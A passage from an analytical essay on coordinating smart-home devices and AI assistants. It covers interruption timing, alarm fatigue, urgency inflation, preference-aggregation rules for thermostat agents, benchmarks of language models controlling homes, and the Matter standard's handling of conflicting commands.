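Timing within an activity mattered too. When the device asked at random during work or study, 18% of the answers were yes. When it asked as someone was moving from one activity to the next, such as sitting down to study, 73% were yes, although that figure comes from only 41 cases. A motion sensor can therefore detect some good moments without identifying the activity. It cannot determine whether the message is worth hearing, and sometimes a message is most useful when people don't want to be interrupted. A message about an open window, for example, has to reach people as they leave, when most of the students did not want to talk.

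Devices that use the same clue to decide when to speak can also end up speaking at once. If ten devices each wait for the resident to come home, they will all start talking at the front door, much as the hundred chargers all started at one in the morning. Even if each device is right about the moment, the resident can't listen to all ten together, so the devices need a shared queue as well as a good estimate of when to speak.

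A speaker is also audible to everyone in the room. The students said yes about as often with a roommate present (50%) as alone (55%), but some said no to avoid disturbing the other person. *Building Proactive Voice Assistants* (2020) also warns that a device could reveal private information to visitors, as a spoken reminder about medication could.

People who only imagine such devices tend to like them. *May I Interrupt?*, an online survey about eight situations in which speakers start conversations, found surprisingly positive ratings, although participants worried about privacy. The older people who lived with I.L.S.A.'s phone calls for months were far less pleased. Better technology or a younger audience may explain the difference, but a survey also can't show how people feel after a hundred reminders.

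Simulated residents are not a reliable substitute for real ones either. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) repeated the dormitory study with simulated residents, who agreed to talk very often while asleep, but much less often than the real students while resting or doing chores, or just after coming home.

### Assistants that can choose silence

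Recent assistants can decide not to speak. *ProAgent* (2025) describes an assistant that uses sensor data to offer help without being asked. In a study with 20 people, 85% gave positive feedback, but 90% had never used such an assistant, so the novelty may have made their feedback more positive. Their comments suggested that an assistant should not speak just because a relevant object is present. For example, someone walking past the washing machine may not want help with laundry.

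*When2Talk* (2026) compares two policies for an assistant in a car. One speaks whenever an event occurs, and the other can speak immediately, speak later or stay silent. When both speak, they give the same message, so any difference in passengers' reactions would come from the timing. In *ProACT* (2026), an assistant for group discussions should speak only if there is evidence that the collaboration is breaking down, and stay silent if the group is already fixing the problem. At home, an assistant that followed this rule would not mention a boiling pot to someone already walking towards it.

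When several people are present, the right moment for an assistant to speak may differ between them. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) uses real group chats and asks the participants themselves when an assistant's contribution would have been welcome. Unlike many earlier tests, which had a single correct answer, it accepts several good moments and treats lasting disagreement as a real difference between people. *Jarvis* (2026) is about spoken meetings, where an assistant's remark takes time away from whoever might have spoken next. In all of these studies, one assistant decides when to speak. A home with ten speaking devices would also need a rule for which one speaks first.

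### 187 alarms per bed per day

Hospitals have the best measurements of what happens when many devices alert the same people. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units, with 77 beds in total, for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes. Trained nurses examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false, and a patient could set one off just by brushing their teeth.

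Hospital staff who hear many false alarms respond more slowly or stop noticing them, which is known as alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues recount a case from 2010 in which a patient died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on duty remembered hearing. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* cites an American survey of more than 1,300 hospital workers, in which 78% said that nuisance alarms reduced trust and led staff to disable alarms inappropriately.

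Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, counted 426 alarms in 40 hours in a coronary care unit in Brazil. Monitors produced 227, and infusion pumps, ventilators and other equipment produced the remaining 199. Reducing false alarms from one kind of device would therefore have left many of the alarms in place.

Devices might also interrupt residents less if they waited briefly before alerting them. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have suppressed most of them, but it would also have delayed the serious ones. Such a delay can matter for a newborn but would rarely matter for a dishwasher alert.

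These counts do not apply to homes. Intensive care patients are critically ill and wear many sensors, and nurses often look after several patients at once. Even a household with 20 device messages a day has a much milder problem. Residents can also unplug a device, which a nurse often cannot do, so they may be more likely to turn alarms off than to stop noticing them.

The cause of the false alarms probably applies in homes too. A manufacturer may be blamed for an emergency its device missed, while other people put up with the false alarms, so it has a reason to make the device too sensitive. Real emergencies are also much rarer at home. If ten devices each raise one false alarm a week and the household has one real emergency in five years, there are 2,600 false alarms for every true one. Residents could therefore learn to ignore alarms even in a quiet home.

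### Devices that overstate their urgency

I.L.S.A.'s coordinator sent alerts and alarms immediately, so an agent could skip the queue by choosing a more serious class for its message. A power auction and the email classifier have the same weakness, because a charger can overstate its needs and any sender can write "as soon as possible". Tone of voice could also mislead. Edwards, Gould and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Spoken Interruptions to Inform Proactive Speech Agent Design*, found that people interrupt sooner when something is urgent and change their wording and delivery to show it. A manufacturer could make its coffee machine sound just as urgent when it is low on beans.

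One defence is to fix in advance which classes of message each device may send. A smoke detector could raise an alarm, while a coffee machine could send only reminders. The coordinator could also record how often residents act on each device's urgent messages, and move messages from a device they rarely act on into the ordinary queue. Rare but serious warnings need an exemption, because a smoke detector may go years without a real fire and delaying its alarm would be dangerous.

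A limit on the total also makes exaggeration less damaging. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) proposes that hospital staff agree on an alert budget before anyone trains a new warning system. In its example, software makes 120 assessments a day, six for each of 20 patients. If 5% lead to an alert and one alert in five is useful, the staff get six alerts a day, about five of them useless. Staff who will accept only two a day, with at least one in three useful, need a system that alerts in no more than 1.7% of assessments. A household could set a similar budget for everything except emergencies. Six pooled messages in a 16-hour day would match an I.L.S.A. interval of 2 hours and 40 minutes.

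### Advertising and payment for interruptions

Some messages serve a device's maker more than the resident. In June 2026, Samsung announced that it was adding Amazon's advertising technology to its televisions so that viewers could buy products from video advertisements (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung thinks you want to buy Amazon products directly on your TV*). A refrigerator with a screen gives its maker a similar opportunity.

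Help and advertising are not always easy to tell apart. Cha and colleagues told the students to imagine three services, modelled on popular ones on Amazon's smart speaker. In one, the speaker reports that toilet paper is running low and offers to recommend products or order more. Another announces the day's sales. The toilet paper message may save the resident a trip to the shop, but the recommended brand may be the one that earns the company most. Horvitz and colleagues' rule counts only the resident's loss from not hearing the message, which is close to zero for most advertisements. Software that also counted the company's revenue could reach the opposite decision with the same formula.

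The dollar amounts in Horvitz and Apacible's work were inputs to a calculation, and no one actually paid them. A home could make senders pay these amounts, for example 37 cents for an interruption that costs the resident 37 cents. Charging the household's own freezer achieves little if the residents both pay and receive the money. A charge could work much better on an advertiser, which has its own money, provided that the resident receives the payment. If the television's maker receives it instead, the maker has a reason to interrupt more often.

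Even a fair price has drawbacks. A rich advertiser could afford to interrupt dinner every evening, and a household short of money might feel obliged to accept. Emergency warnings would have to be free, which would again reward anyone who passed off an advertisement as a warning.

A refundable deposit would charge senders only for useless messages. Suppose a sender must deposit 50 cents with each urgent message and gets it back if the resident marks the message as useful. A sender whose messages are useful nine times out of ten would lose an average of 5 cents per message, while one whose messages are useful one time in five would lose 40 cents. However, a resident who keeps the forfeited deposits has a reason to mark every message as useless. Giving the money to charity would remove that incentive, but the resident would then get no compensation for the interruption.

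## How residents' wishes are turned into weights, limits and votes

A resident who marks a message as useful gives a device unusually clear feedback, but most wishes reach devices through vaguer signals, such as a turn of a dial. Suppose a resident who sits down to read at eight on a cold Tuesday evening feels chilly and turns the thermostat up to 21 °C. The resident wants to be warm while reading tonight, unless that costs a lot. The thermostat learns from such changes and shares control of the heating with a saving agent that requests 18 °C.

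| Stage | What remains of the wish | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wish | Warm while reading tonight, unless it costs a lot | – |
| Turn of the dial | 21 °C | The reading and the limit on cost |
| Stored record | 21 °C, Tuesday, 20:00 | Who turned the dial |
| Learned rule | 21 °C at 20:00 every weekday | That it was for one evening |
| Combined decision | 19.5 °C, halfway to 18 °C | Half of the extra warmth |

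The resident is still chilly on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the heating may warm an empty room, even though no part of the system has malfunctioned. More sensors or a question to the resident could recover some of the information lost in the early stages, but the final loss comes from the arithmetic that combines the two requests.

### Six ways to combine 21 °C and 18 °C

In the formulas below, t is the room temperature, tᵢ is the temperature agent i requests, and uᵢ(t) is the score agent i gives to temperature t. The comfort agent's score, u₁, rises in a straight line from 0 at 18 °C to 1 at 21 °C. The saving agent's score, u₂, falls from 1 to 0 over the same range.

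| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise w₁u₁(t) + w₂u₂(t) | 21 °C if w₁ is larger, 18 °C if w₂ is larger |
| Hard limit | Maximise u₂(t), provided that t ≥ 19 °C | 19 °C |
| Strict priority | Maximise u₁(t), and use u₂(t) only to break ties | 21 °C |
| Average | (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) ÷ n | 19.5 °C |
| Median | The middle value of t₁, t₂, …, tₙ | 19.5 °C, if the rule takes the midpoint of two middle values |
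| Nash bargaining product | Maximise (u₁(t) − d₁) × (u₂(t) − d₂) | 19.5 °C if d₁ and d₂ are 0 |

Under the weighted sum, moving a slider from 49% comfort to 51% takes the room from 18 °C to 21 °C, although a resident might expect only a slight change. The jump occurs because the scores are straight lines, so each degree matters as much as the last. If each agent's loss instead grows with the square of the distance from its request, the best temperature is the weighted average of the requests, (w₁t₁ + w₂t₂) ÷ (w₁ + w₂). Equal weights then give 19.5 °C, and doubling the comfort agent's weight gives 20 °C. The shape of the scores can therefore matter as much as the weights, but a slider shows only the weights.

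Hard limits are easier for a resident to understand. In *A Multiagent Architecture to Support the Implementation of Sustainable Households*, Martins (2021) simulated a home that follows one of three policies, called Green, Bill and Comfort. The Green and Bill simulations also used a "critical satisfaction" level, such as 20% or 50%. A household could probably choose such settings in a minute. But once a limit is met, further improvement doesn't count, so a room with a limit of 19 °C stays at 19 °C even on a night when another degree would cost almost nothing.

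The Nash bargaining product multiplies each agent's gain over its fallback (dᵢ), which is what it would get without an agreement. Inflating an agent's rewards brings it no extra influence, because multiplying all of its scores by ten makes every product ten times larger and leaves the same temperature on top. The choice of fallback, however, can change the result. If an old timer would take over without an agreement and heat the house at the wrong hours, scoring 1/3 for comfort and 0 for saving, the best product is at 20 °C instead of 19.5 °C, because the comfort agent has less to lose. Whoever chooses the fallback therefore influences every later bargain, even if the home never uses the timer.

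### One more saving device

The family now buys another appliance whose energy-saving software also requests 18 °C. No resident has changed their mind, but four of the six rules give a different result.

| Rule | One saving agent | Two saving agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 19.5 °C | 19 °C |
| Nash product, with fallbacks of 0 | 19.5 °C | 19 °C |
| Median | 19.5 °C | 18 °C |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Every setting from 18 to 21 °C ties | 18 °C |
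| Hard limit of 19 °C | 19 °C | 19 °C |
| Strict priority for comfort | 21 °C | 21 °C |

One remedy is to give each objective a single vote, which all its agents share. Each saving agent would then have half a vote, and the average would return to 19.5 °C. But somebody must decide which agents are duplicates. Suppose a bill agent and a carbon agent both request 18 °C. A resident who cares about money and the climate has two reasons to save, and perhaps both should count. If the resident cares only about money, the carbon agent adds a vote that represents nobody's wish. The requests are identical in both cases, so the software can't use them to tell which case applies.

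Averaging also rewards exaggeration. Suppose a comfort agent wants 21 °C, a saving agent wants 18 °C, and the thermostat accepts requests from 5 °C to 30 °C. If the comfort agent reports 24 °C and the saving agent reports 18 °C, the average is 21 °C. The saving agent can bring it back to 18 °C by reporting 12 °C. The exaggeration ends with the comfort agent at its maximum of 30 °C and the saving agent at 6 °C, which average 18 °C. The saving agent gets the temperature it wants only because the permitted range extends further below 18 °C than above it.

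Using the median request discourages exaggeration. Suppose a third agent, for good sleep, requests 19 °C, so that the requests are 18, 19 and 21 °C. The median is 19 °C, and it stays there if the comfort agent reports 24 °C or even 30 °C instead of 21 °C. The comfort agent could change the result only by reporting less than 19 °C, which would make the room colder. No agent can therefore gain by misreporting, provided that each prefers temperatures closer to its true target.

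The median protects against exaggerated votes only when the number of votes is odd. With two agents, the median is the average of their votes, so an agent that wants 21 °C can get it by reporting 24 °C against the other's 18 °C. A household can prevent this by adding a fixed vote of its own, say 20 °C. The median is then 20 °C whether the agent reports 21 °C or 24 °C.

Duplicate agents can still shift the median. When a second saving agent joins the three, the middle values are 18 and 19 °C, and a third saving agent brings the median down to 18 °C. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly anyone feels. The comfort agent's 21 °C counts the same whether it represents a newborn baby or someone who could put on a jumper.

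### When the voters are criteria

Temperatures, unlike whole plans for an evening, lie on a single scale, which makes them unusually easy to vote on. Suppose a home can heat the living room in three ways.

| Plan | Temperature | Cost | Audible noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: heat pump in the evening | 21 °C | €2.00 | 2 hours |
| B: heat pump in the afternoon, on cheap power | 20 °C | €1.00 | 3 hours |
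| C: small electric heater | 19 °C | €1.50 | None |

When warmth, cost and quiet each count as one vote, it can happen that no plan wins. For example, plan A could beat plan B on warmth and quiet, plan B could beat plan C on warmth and cost, and plan C could beat plan A on cost and quiet. Each plan would then lose to another by two votes to one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that when there are three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of voters' rankings into one consistent overall ranking while meeting three conditions. If all voters prefer one option to another, the overall ranking must too. The overall order of any two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two. No single voter may dictate the result. Simpkins and Isbell relied on a result of this kind when they accepted their learned switch as a dictator.

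The case for the conditions is different when the voters are criteria rather than residents. A resident who never wins has a complaint, but a criterion such as cost can't be treated unfairly. Letting one criterion act as dictator may even be reasonable if that criterion is fire safety. For everyday choices it is wasteful, since a home that always put warmth first would spend any amount of money on the smallest gain in warmth.

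Arrow's theorem assumes that voters supply only rankings, but a home's criteria also come with amounts. If plan A is one degree warmer than plan B and costs €1.00 more, a rule that uses those amounts can avoid the circle. However, Amartya Sen later showed that using numbers does not avoid the theorem's result if one voter's units cannot be compared with another's. The home therefore needs an exchange rate between degrees, euros and hours of noise, and the best plan depends on that rate.

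| Value of one degree | Cost of an hour of noise | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| €0.50 | €0.10 | B |
| €0.50 | €0.40 | C |
| €1.50 | €0.10 | A |

Each plan is best under one of these sets of values, and none of the sets is unreasonable. The exchange rate for electricity comes from the bill, but the rates for warmth and quiet must come from the residents. Residents can state these rates, or software can estimate them from what residents do.

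### Wishes that no device represents

Under all six rules, a wish that no agent represents has no influence. A resident's wish for a quiet kitchen during a phone call, for example, adds no term to the sum, no vote to the median and no factor to the product. Adding an agent for quiet solves that case, but every added agent reduces the influence of the others. A hard limit, such as no dishwasher between six and seven, avoids this problem, but someone has to think of it before the call.

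Some wishes are about who makes a decision rather than its outcome. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) describes a participant who noticed that his air conditioner was running for ten or more hours a day. He raised the setting by one degree, which cut this to six or seven hours, and accepted the lost comfort because it was his "conscious decision". If a saving agent had made the same change, the temperature and bill would have been the same, but he might well have objected, and a score based only on temperature and cost cannot represent that difference.

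Wishes also change with the situation. Designers can in principle give each situation its own weights, but Mandarić and Ježić warn in *Negotiation-Enabled Multi-Agent System for Service Provisioning in Multi-User Scenarios* that every extra factor multiplies the combinations a system must handle. Four bands of outdoor temperature, four parts of the day, five activities, whether there are guests, and whether anyone is ill make 320 combinations. A resident who corrected the thermostat three times a week would need about two years to give one example of each, even if no combination was repeated.

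### What a thermostat learns from a correction

Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had a Nest, the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks. The Nest built a schedule from the changes people made but could not detect their reasons. One man turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked the heat, and the thermostat treated this as a new daily routine. He told the researchers, "It makes assumptions, and I don't like the assumptions," and considered removing the thermostat.

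Nine participants found that the Nest remembered their settings well enough, often because they kept a regular schedule. Eight found that it learned poorly, and some adapted to it. One man adjusted the temperature constantly in the first week because it was fun, and found that the learned schedule was "all over the map". He erased it and limited himself to three changes a day. The participants were mostly well-off people with technical skills, and 18 of the 19 main users were men, so other households might have had more trouble.

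Yang and Newman propose that residents should be able to flag a change as an exception, which the thermostat would obey but not learn from. But they note that people often do not know at the time whether a change is exceptional, as when a daughter's visit may last a weekend or the whole summer.

In a British field study, *It is too Hot*, Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016) put experimental thermostats in 30 homes for a month. Each household received a £100 heating budget and kept whatever it didn't spend, while the price of energy changed every half hour between 5 and 35 pence. The thermostats lowered the temperature as the price rose, and the researchers compared three ways of setting this trade-off between cost and warmth.

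| Design | How residents set the trade-off | What happens after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Sliders for the temperature at each price level | The thermostat uses the new setting |
| Direct learning | The thermostat learns from corrections | It updates its estimate and heats to the new estimate |
| Indirect learning | The thermostat learns from corrections | It obeys for an hour, then returns to its estimate |

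The direct design treated each correction as uncertain evidence, so a single press might not change the temperature. One woman noticed that she needed about four presses to change it by half a degree. The indirect design responded at once, but its users were more likely to misunderstand it. Some thought it was learning the temperature they liked at a certain time of day, when it was learning the temperature they liked at a certain price. They might therefore have corrected it at bedtime and expected it to use the same setting at bedtime in future.

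All three designs had a "boost" button that turned the heating on for an hour. The learning designs ignored boosts when they updated their estimates, so pressing the button in effect marked an exception. Most people used it that way, for instance on very cold mornings, but some pressed it because energy was cheap. "I liked when it said £0.05," said a woman with the indirect design. By ignoring her boosts, the thermostat lost evidence of the trade-off it was meant to learn.

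The learning designs had only two inputs, the chosen temperature and the current price. The residents' choices also depended on the weather, whether anyone was home, and whether they were showering, cooking or sitting still. Leaving out these influences can mislead the software. Suppose a resident chooses 21 °C in the afternoon, when the price is 10 pence, and 19 °C in the evening, when it is 30 pence. A straight line through these points predicts 21.5 °C at 5 pence. That night the price falls to 5 pence, the bedroom heats up, and the resident, who sleeps best at 17 °C, turns it down to that temperature. The best-fitting line through all three points now rises from 18.7 °C at 5 pence to 19.4 °C at 30 pence, so the thermostat would heat more when energy is more expensive. The real thermostats used a more careful statistical method, but it also could not separate the effect of sleep from the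 effect of price.

Two participants described errors of this kind, including one who came home to an overheated house. Most participants were content, and everyone interviewed was happy to let the thermostat respond to prices for them. Use and savings did not differ significantly between the three designs, but with ten households in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference.

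Learning from corrections probably also favours comfort over saving, since people change a thermostat when they feel cold but seldom because of the bill. Yang and Newman found that many participants adjusted the temperature for comfort, so the learned schedules were often inefficient. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, tested smart thermostats in two field experiments with 18 months of data. Blonz et al. (2025) cite that work as evidence that such thermostats may not save energy by themselves, and add that people may avoid or undo the automation.

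Residents can instead agree to a saving rule in advance. Georgia Tech (2024) describes a study of more than 2,100 people in the Toronto area who let their thermostats cool or heat the house early under a tariff with higher peak prices. A single agreement covers hundreds of evenings, including some on which the resident would have refused.

Residents can also decide how much to delegate. Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2016) tested two versions of Tariff Agent, a program that switches a household's electricity tariff. Users could choose at any time whether it only made suggestions, acted with partial autonomy or acted alone. In the trials, which had 10 and 12 participants, this flexibility helped to keep people engaged despite occasional mistakes, and they took responsibility for bad outcomes. This may hide faults, because residents who blame themselves have less reason to correct the device.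 One Nest owner, for example, thought it was "probably my fault" that his thermostat had stopped learning after he deleted some settings.

### When residents disagree

The setting on a dial also does not show whose wish it reflects. One father in the Nest study programmed the schedule by hand because he did not want the thermostat to learn from his family, who he thought chose needlessly high or low temperatures. He may have been right about the waste, but his family lost their influence on the schedule.

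Voting gives everyone a say, and Mandarić and Ježić list several rules for it. Under the plurality rule, the option with the most first places wins. Under the anti-plurality rule, the option with the fewest last places wins. The Borda rule gives points for each rank, and the option with the most points wins. Suppose two of four housemates prefer 22 °C, then 20 °C, then 18 °C. A third prefers 20 °C, then 18 °C, then 22 °C, and the fourth prefers 18 °C, then 20 °C, then 22 °C. Under plurality, 22 °C wins, although half of the housemates like it least. Under Borda, with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, 20 °C wins with 5 points, ahead of 22 °C with 4 and 18 °C with 3. It also wins under anti-plurality, because nobody ranks it last.

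Mandarić and Ježić prefer negotiation to voting. In their proposal, an agent predicts each resident's preferences, and the resident sets a flexibility factor to show how far the result may depart from them. They warn against passing a proposal along a chain of agents, since the final version may reflect none of the preferences that the first agents represented. They give no test results. Residents would be tempted to understate their flexibility, because those who claimed to have none would presumably give up less.

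*Routine Creation in Multi-User Contexts* (Barricelli and Fogli, 2023) describes an add-on for Amazon's voice assistant that settles conflicts between routines by comparing residents' reasons for them. Every resident ranks nine motives, including study, rest, health, entertainment and saving energy, and gives a motive for each routine. The add-on checks each new scheduled routine against the existing ones. When two conflict, the routine whose motive its owner ranked higher takes priority. If the motives are ranked equally, the system compares the residents' age groups, and if those are also equal, the routine created first takes priority.

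Barricelli and Fogli added motives because the youngest residents would keep losing under a system based on age alone. In their example, a student needs light to study for an exam while an adult wants to relax in front of the television. If the student ranks study first and the adult ranks relaxation fifth, the student wins. If the adult also ranks relaxation first, the motives tie and the adult wins on age. The method assumes that a first place means the same to both people, and anyone can move a favourite motive to the top. Barricelli and Fogli tested the system with a family of three and a group of four housemates, who completed their tasks and liked it, but seven people are too few to show whether anyone would manipulate the rankings.

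Systems can also take residents' temporary needs into account. *Multi-user conflict resolution mechanisms for smart home environments* describes a system that gives special treatment to residents who are ill, preparing for an exam or visiting as guests. If one person has such a need, the devices adapt to that person automatically. If several people have the same need but very different preferences, the system suggests options for them to discuss. The researchers tested this with 84 students and teachers, who acted out family scenes in groups of four in front of a projected simulation of a home. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their satisfaction with automatic decisions at 5.85 and with a mix of automatic decisions and discussion at 5.55.

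The small difference suggests that people did not insist on discussing everything. However, the researchers had explained beforehand why special needs mattered, and they did not test a version that ignored those needs. No participant was actually cold or ill. Most were men under 26, and none was a mother, so the results are weak evidence about families in which one person does most of the caregiving.

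### Knowing when to ask

Language models can now act on sentences such as "the dining room feels like a steamer", which let residents express wishes they could not express with a dial. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tests how well models do this, using 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. The tasks cover direct commands, vague requests, remembered preferences and lasting rules. A model passes a task only if it reaches the right result and leaves unrelated devices alone. The second requirement gives some protection to unstated wishes, since a resident may have left the hall light on for a reason.

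Each model ran in two modes. In single-answer mode, it received a full description of the home and replied once. In interactive mode, it started with a list of rooms and devices and looked up the rest as needed. The last two columns show the number of errors in single-answer mode.

| Model | Vague requests, single answer | Vague requests, interactive | Asked when it should have acted | Acted when it should have asked |
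|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 92.0% | 33 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3% | 91.3% | 14 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.0% | 84.7% | 60 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.3% | 85.3% | 85 | 26 |

All four models did better when they could look things up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to act too soon, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to ask too many questions. Newer models have replaced these, so the scores probably understate what current assistants can do.

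An assistant should ask a question when acting on its best guess has a higher expected cost than asking. Suppose it is 70% sure that "it's chilly in here" is a request for more heating rather than for somebody to close the window, and that a wrong guess would cost the resident 50 cents in wasted heat and annoyance. Acting at once has an expected cost of 15 cents, so a question that takes 10 cents' worth of attention is worthwhile. If the assistant is 90% sure, the expected cost of acting falls to 5 cents and it should act. *SMH-Bench* counts needless questions and wrong actions equally, although a needless question about a lamp is a smaller nuisance than a wrongly unlocked door.

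Lasting rules were harder than single commands. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, carried out 94.0% of simple commands in the interactive mode but set up only 64.0% of scheduled or conditional rules correctly. It scored 86.0% on tasks that relied on remembered preferences. In one failure, a user wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on at half brightness whenever someone was there. The model found suitable sensors and asked for confirmation, but never created the rule. Such errors matter more than a single mistaken command because a faulty rule stays in effect after the conversation ends.

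Each task in *SMH-Bench* also has a correct answer, which another language model helped to write. For "the room is too dark", one answer sets two lights to 80% brightness and fully opens a curtain. A real resident may have no exact brightness in mind and may decide only after seeing the result. None of the seven task categories covers two residents who want different things.

An assistant could also ask about trade-offs, for example whether a resident would accept one degree less to save 40 cents. The answer would supply the exchange rate between comfort and money that a weighted sum needs, but only if the 40 cents is right. If it is wrong, the resident has agreed to a different trade-off from the one they will get. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) tested a home energy assistant on 120 queries with data from four real homes. The assistant was right on 86% of device-control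 queries but only 49% of those that required a cost estimate.

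## Who arbitrates: one coordinator, many agents or the residents

An assistant that turns down the heating to save 40 cents acts as an arbiter, because it settles a conflict between comfort and cost. Most homes already have several arbiters that nobody chose. For example, a resident may set the living room to 21 °C at 18:00, and five minutes later an energy-saving app may send the same thermostat a command for 18 °C.

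| Arbiter | Likely result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Last command | 18 °C | Which message arrived later |
| Fixed rule that people outrank apps | 21 °C | Whoever wrote the rule |
| Hub in the home | Either | The hub's settings, often the ones it came with |
| Platform company | Either | Software that the company can change with an update |
| Language-model coordinator | Probably 21 °C | How the model interprets the two requests |
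| Resident | Whatever the resident chooses | Whether the resident notices the change |

The last-command rule needs no coordinator and no information about who sent what. It works well when one person changes their mind, because the newer command replaces the older one. It works badly between a person and a program, because an app that repeats its command every five minutes will always override the person. The fixed rule corrects this but needs a time limit. Without one, a resident who turns up the heating and then goes out will heat an empty house all evening.

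### Several controllers and one thermostat

Matter lets a device belong to several control systems at once, so one resident can use Apple's app and another Amazon's. Each system's secure virtual network is called a fabric. According to matter-smarthome's *Matter 1.6*, a certified device must support at least five fabrics, and Apple Home uses two of them.

Every Matter device also has an access control list, which the chip maker Espressif says specifies who can do what on that device. The list can block a controller that lacks permission, but it can't resolve a conflict between two controllers that both have it. In that case the last command applies, according to the smart home website Smartioleb.

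The thermostat section of Matter 1.5.1, reproduced in the open-source project Matter.js, sets some limits on the last command. Users can set a minimum and maximum temperature, and the thermostat returns an error if a controller requests a setting outside that range. A thermostat that switches automatically between heating and cooling must also keep a gap between the heating and cooling settings. Suppose it heats below 20 °C, cools above 24 °C and needs a gap of at least 2 °C. If a controller raises the heating setting to 23 °C, the thermostat moves the cooling setting to 25 °C. This stops the heating and cooling from working against each other, but the person who chose 24 °C may now get a warmer room.

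A thermostat can record whether its current setting came from an occupant, a schedule or another source, such as the electricity company. An energy program could use this record to avoid overriding a resident's changes. But the record is optional, covers only the latest change and does not identify which resident made it.

Matter 1.6, released in June 2026, lets a controller send a thermostat a suggestion instead of a command. According to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup*, the suggestion is time-limited and proposes one of the thermostat's presets. The thermostat checks it against the user's preferences and current conditions, and returns a standard reason if it declines. If someone has just adjusted the thermostat by hand, it can decline a suggestion that arrives moments later from another source. In the example, the room would then stay at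 21 °C.

A reference page for developers, *Module thermostatsuggestionnotfollowingreason*, lists eight reasons a thermostat may not follow a suggestion, including vacation mode, a demand response event, and conflicting suggestions that the thermostat cannot choose between. Matter 1.6 therefore lets a thermostat report an unresolved conflict, but it does not specify how to resolve one. According to matter-smarthome, the decision logic is up to the manufacturer. Two thermostats could receive the same suggestions, act differently and both comply with the standard. A thermostat is also poorly placed to judge whether the heating or the car should get the last 3 kW of available power.

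### What the platforms do in late 2026

Platforms have mostly worked on sharing devices rather than on settling conflicts over them. According to an undated guide from the chip maker NXP, the Matter specification of the time did not cover how to keep several administrators of one fabric (a Matter network) synchronized. Matter 1.6 adds Joint Fabric, which lets controllers from different companies manage one shared network and see the same devices. In *CSA Matter 1.6 Release*, Montenegro, Son and colleagues recommend it for homes where people use different systems. It saves them from setting up every device twice, but sharing devices does not determine whose command should take priority.

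Adoption of Joint Fabric is likely to be slow. It is optional, according to CableLabs' *What Is Joint Fabric?* (2026). An earlier method of sharing devices came out in November 2024, but by the time of Matter 1.6 no platform was using it to synchronise its fabric with another platform's. In July 2026, certification for the previous version, Matter 1.5, was still rare enough to make the news, as in Wilmot's *Homey just became one of the few smart home platforms* (2026). Most homes therefore probably still rely on direct commands.

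Samsung may be planning a more active arbiter. *Samsung is testing agentic SmartThings features to run smarter automations* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that the SmartThings app's code contains text for a feature called "Agentic Home". A user could type a goal, such as a lower electricity bill, and the app would recommend changes and track progress. It might also let outside AI agents control the home. The code is unfinished, and Samsung may never release the feature. If it does, the feature will need a way to handle conflicting goals, such as when one resident types "cut the bill" and another types "keep the bedrooms warm".

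### When one coordinator makes sense

Wagner compared I.L.S.A. with the Massachusetts home and suggested three criteria for choosing central control: how many agents use a resource, whether it comes from a single source, and how strongly they compete for it. Hot water meets all three, because several appliances draw on one tank and often need it at the same time. Noise is more local, so a television and a vacuum cleaner in different rooms don't need to coordinate.

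By these criteria, electricity in the Massachusetts home should probably have had a manager too, because nearly every appliance drew power through the same connection, which sometimes came close to its limit. The residents' attention is similar, and I.L.S.A. did have a coordinator for it. A home could therefore have one coordinator for power, hot water and messages, while devices in the same room settle noise and light among themselves.

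Security was another reason for Wagner's choice of a coordinator. If agents coordinate directly, one badly written or malicious agent from another company can disrupt the whole system. With a coordinator, the developers can put the critical behaviour in software they wrote themselves.

Wagner objects to central control because the coordinator can become a bottleneck, everything depends on it, devices may lose their connection to it, and participants may want to keep information private. The bottleneck hardly matters with ten appliances. Failure matters more, so each device needs a fallback, and the fallbacks have to work together. If all four devices in the 9 kW home returned to full power when the coordinator crashed, they would draw 15 kW, but if the charger waited, the other three would draw 8 kW.

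Privacy depends on where the coordinator runs. To plan well, it needs to store when people shower, when they leave for work and perhaps who is ill. These records can stay in the house if the coordinator runs on a hub there, but not if it runs on a company's servers.

Central control also concentrates power, which Wagner does not discuss. A company that coordinates millions of homes could run its own appliances slightly sooner than a competitor's, and households probably wouldn't notice a dishwasher that always waits an extra 20 minutes. The company could also change the priorities in every home overnight. Dividing control among ten manufacturers would limit each one's power, but each could blame the others for a problem such as a cold shower. Residents are better protected if they can replace the coordinator without replacing the appliances, which requires open standards such as Matter.

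### *Worse Together*: one agent for each person

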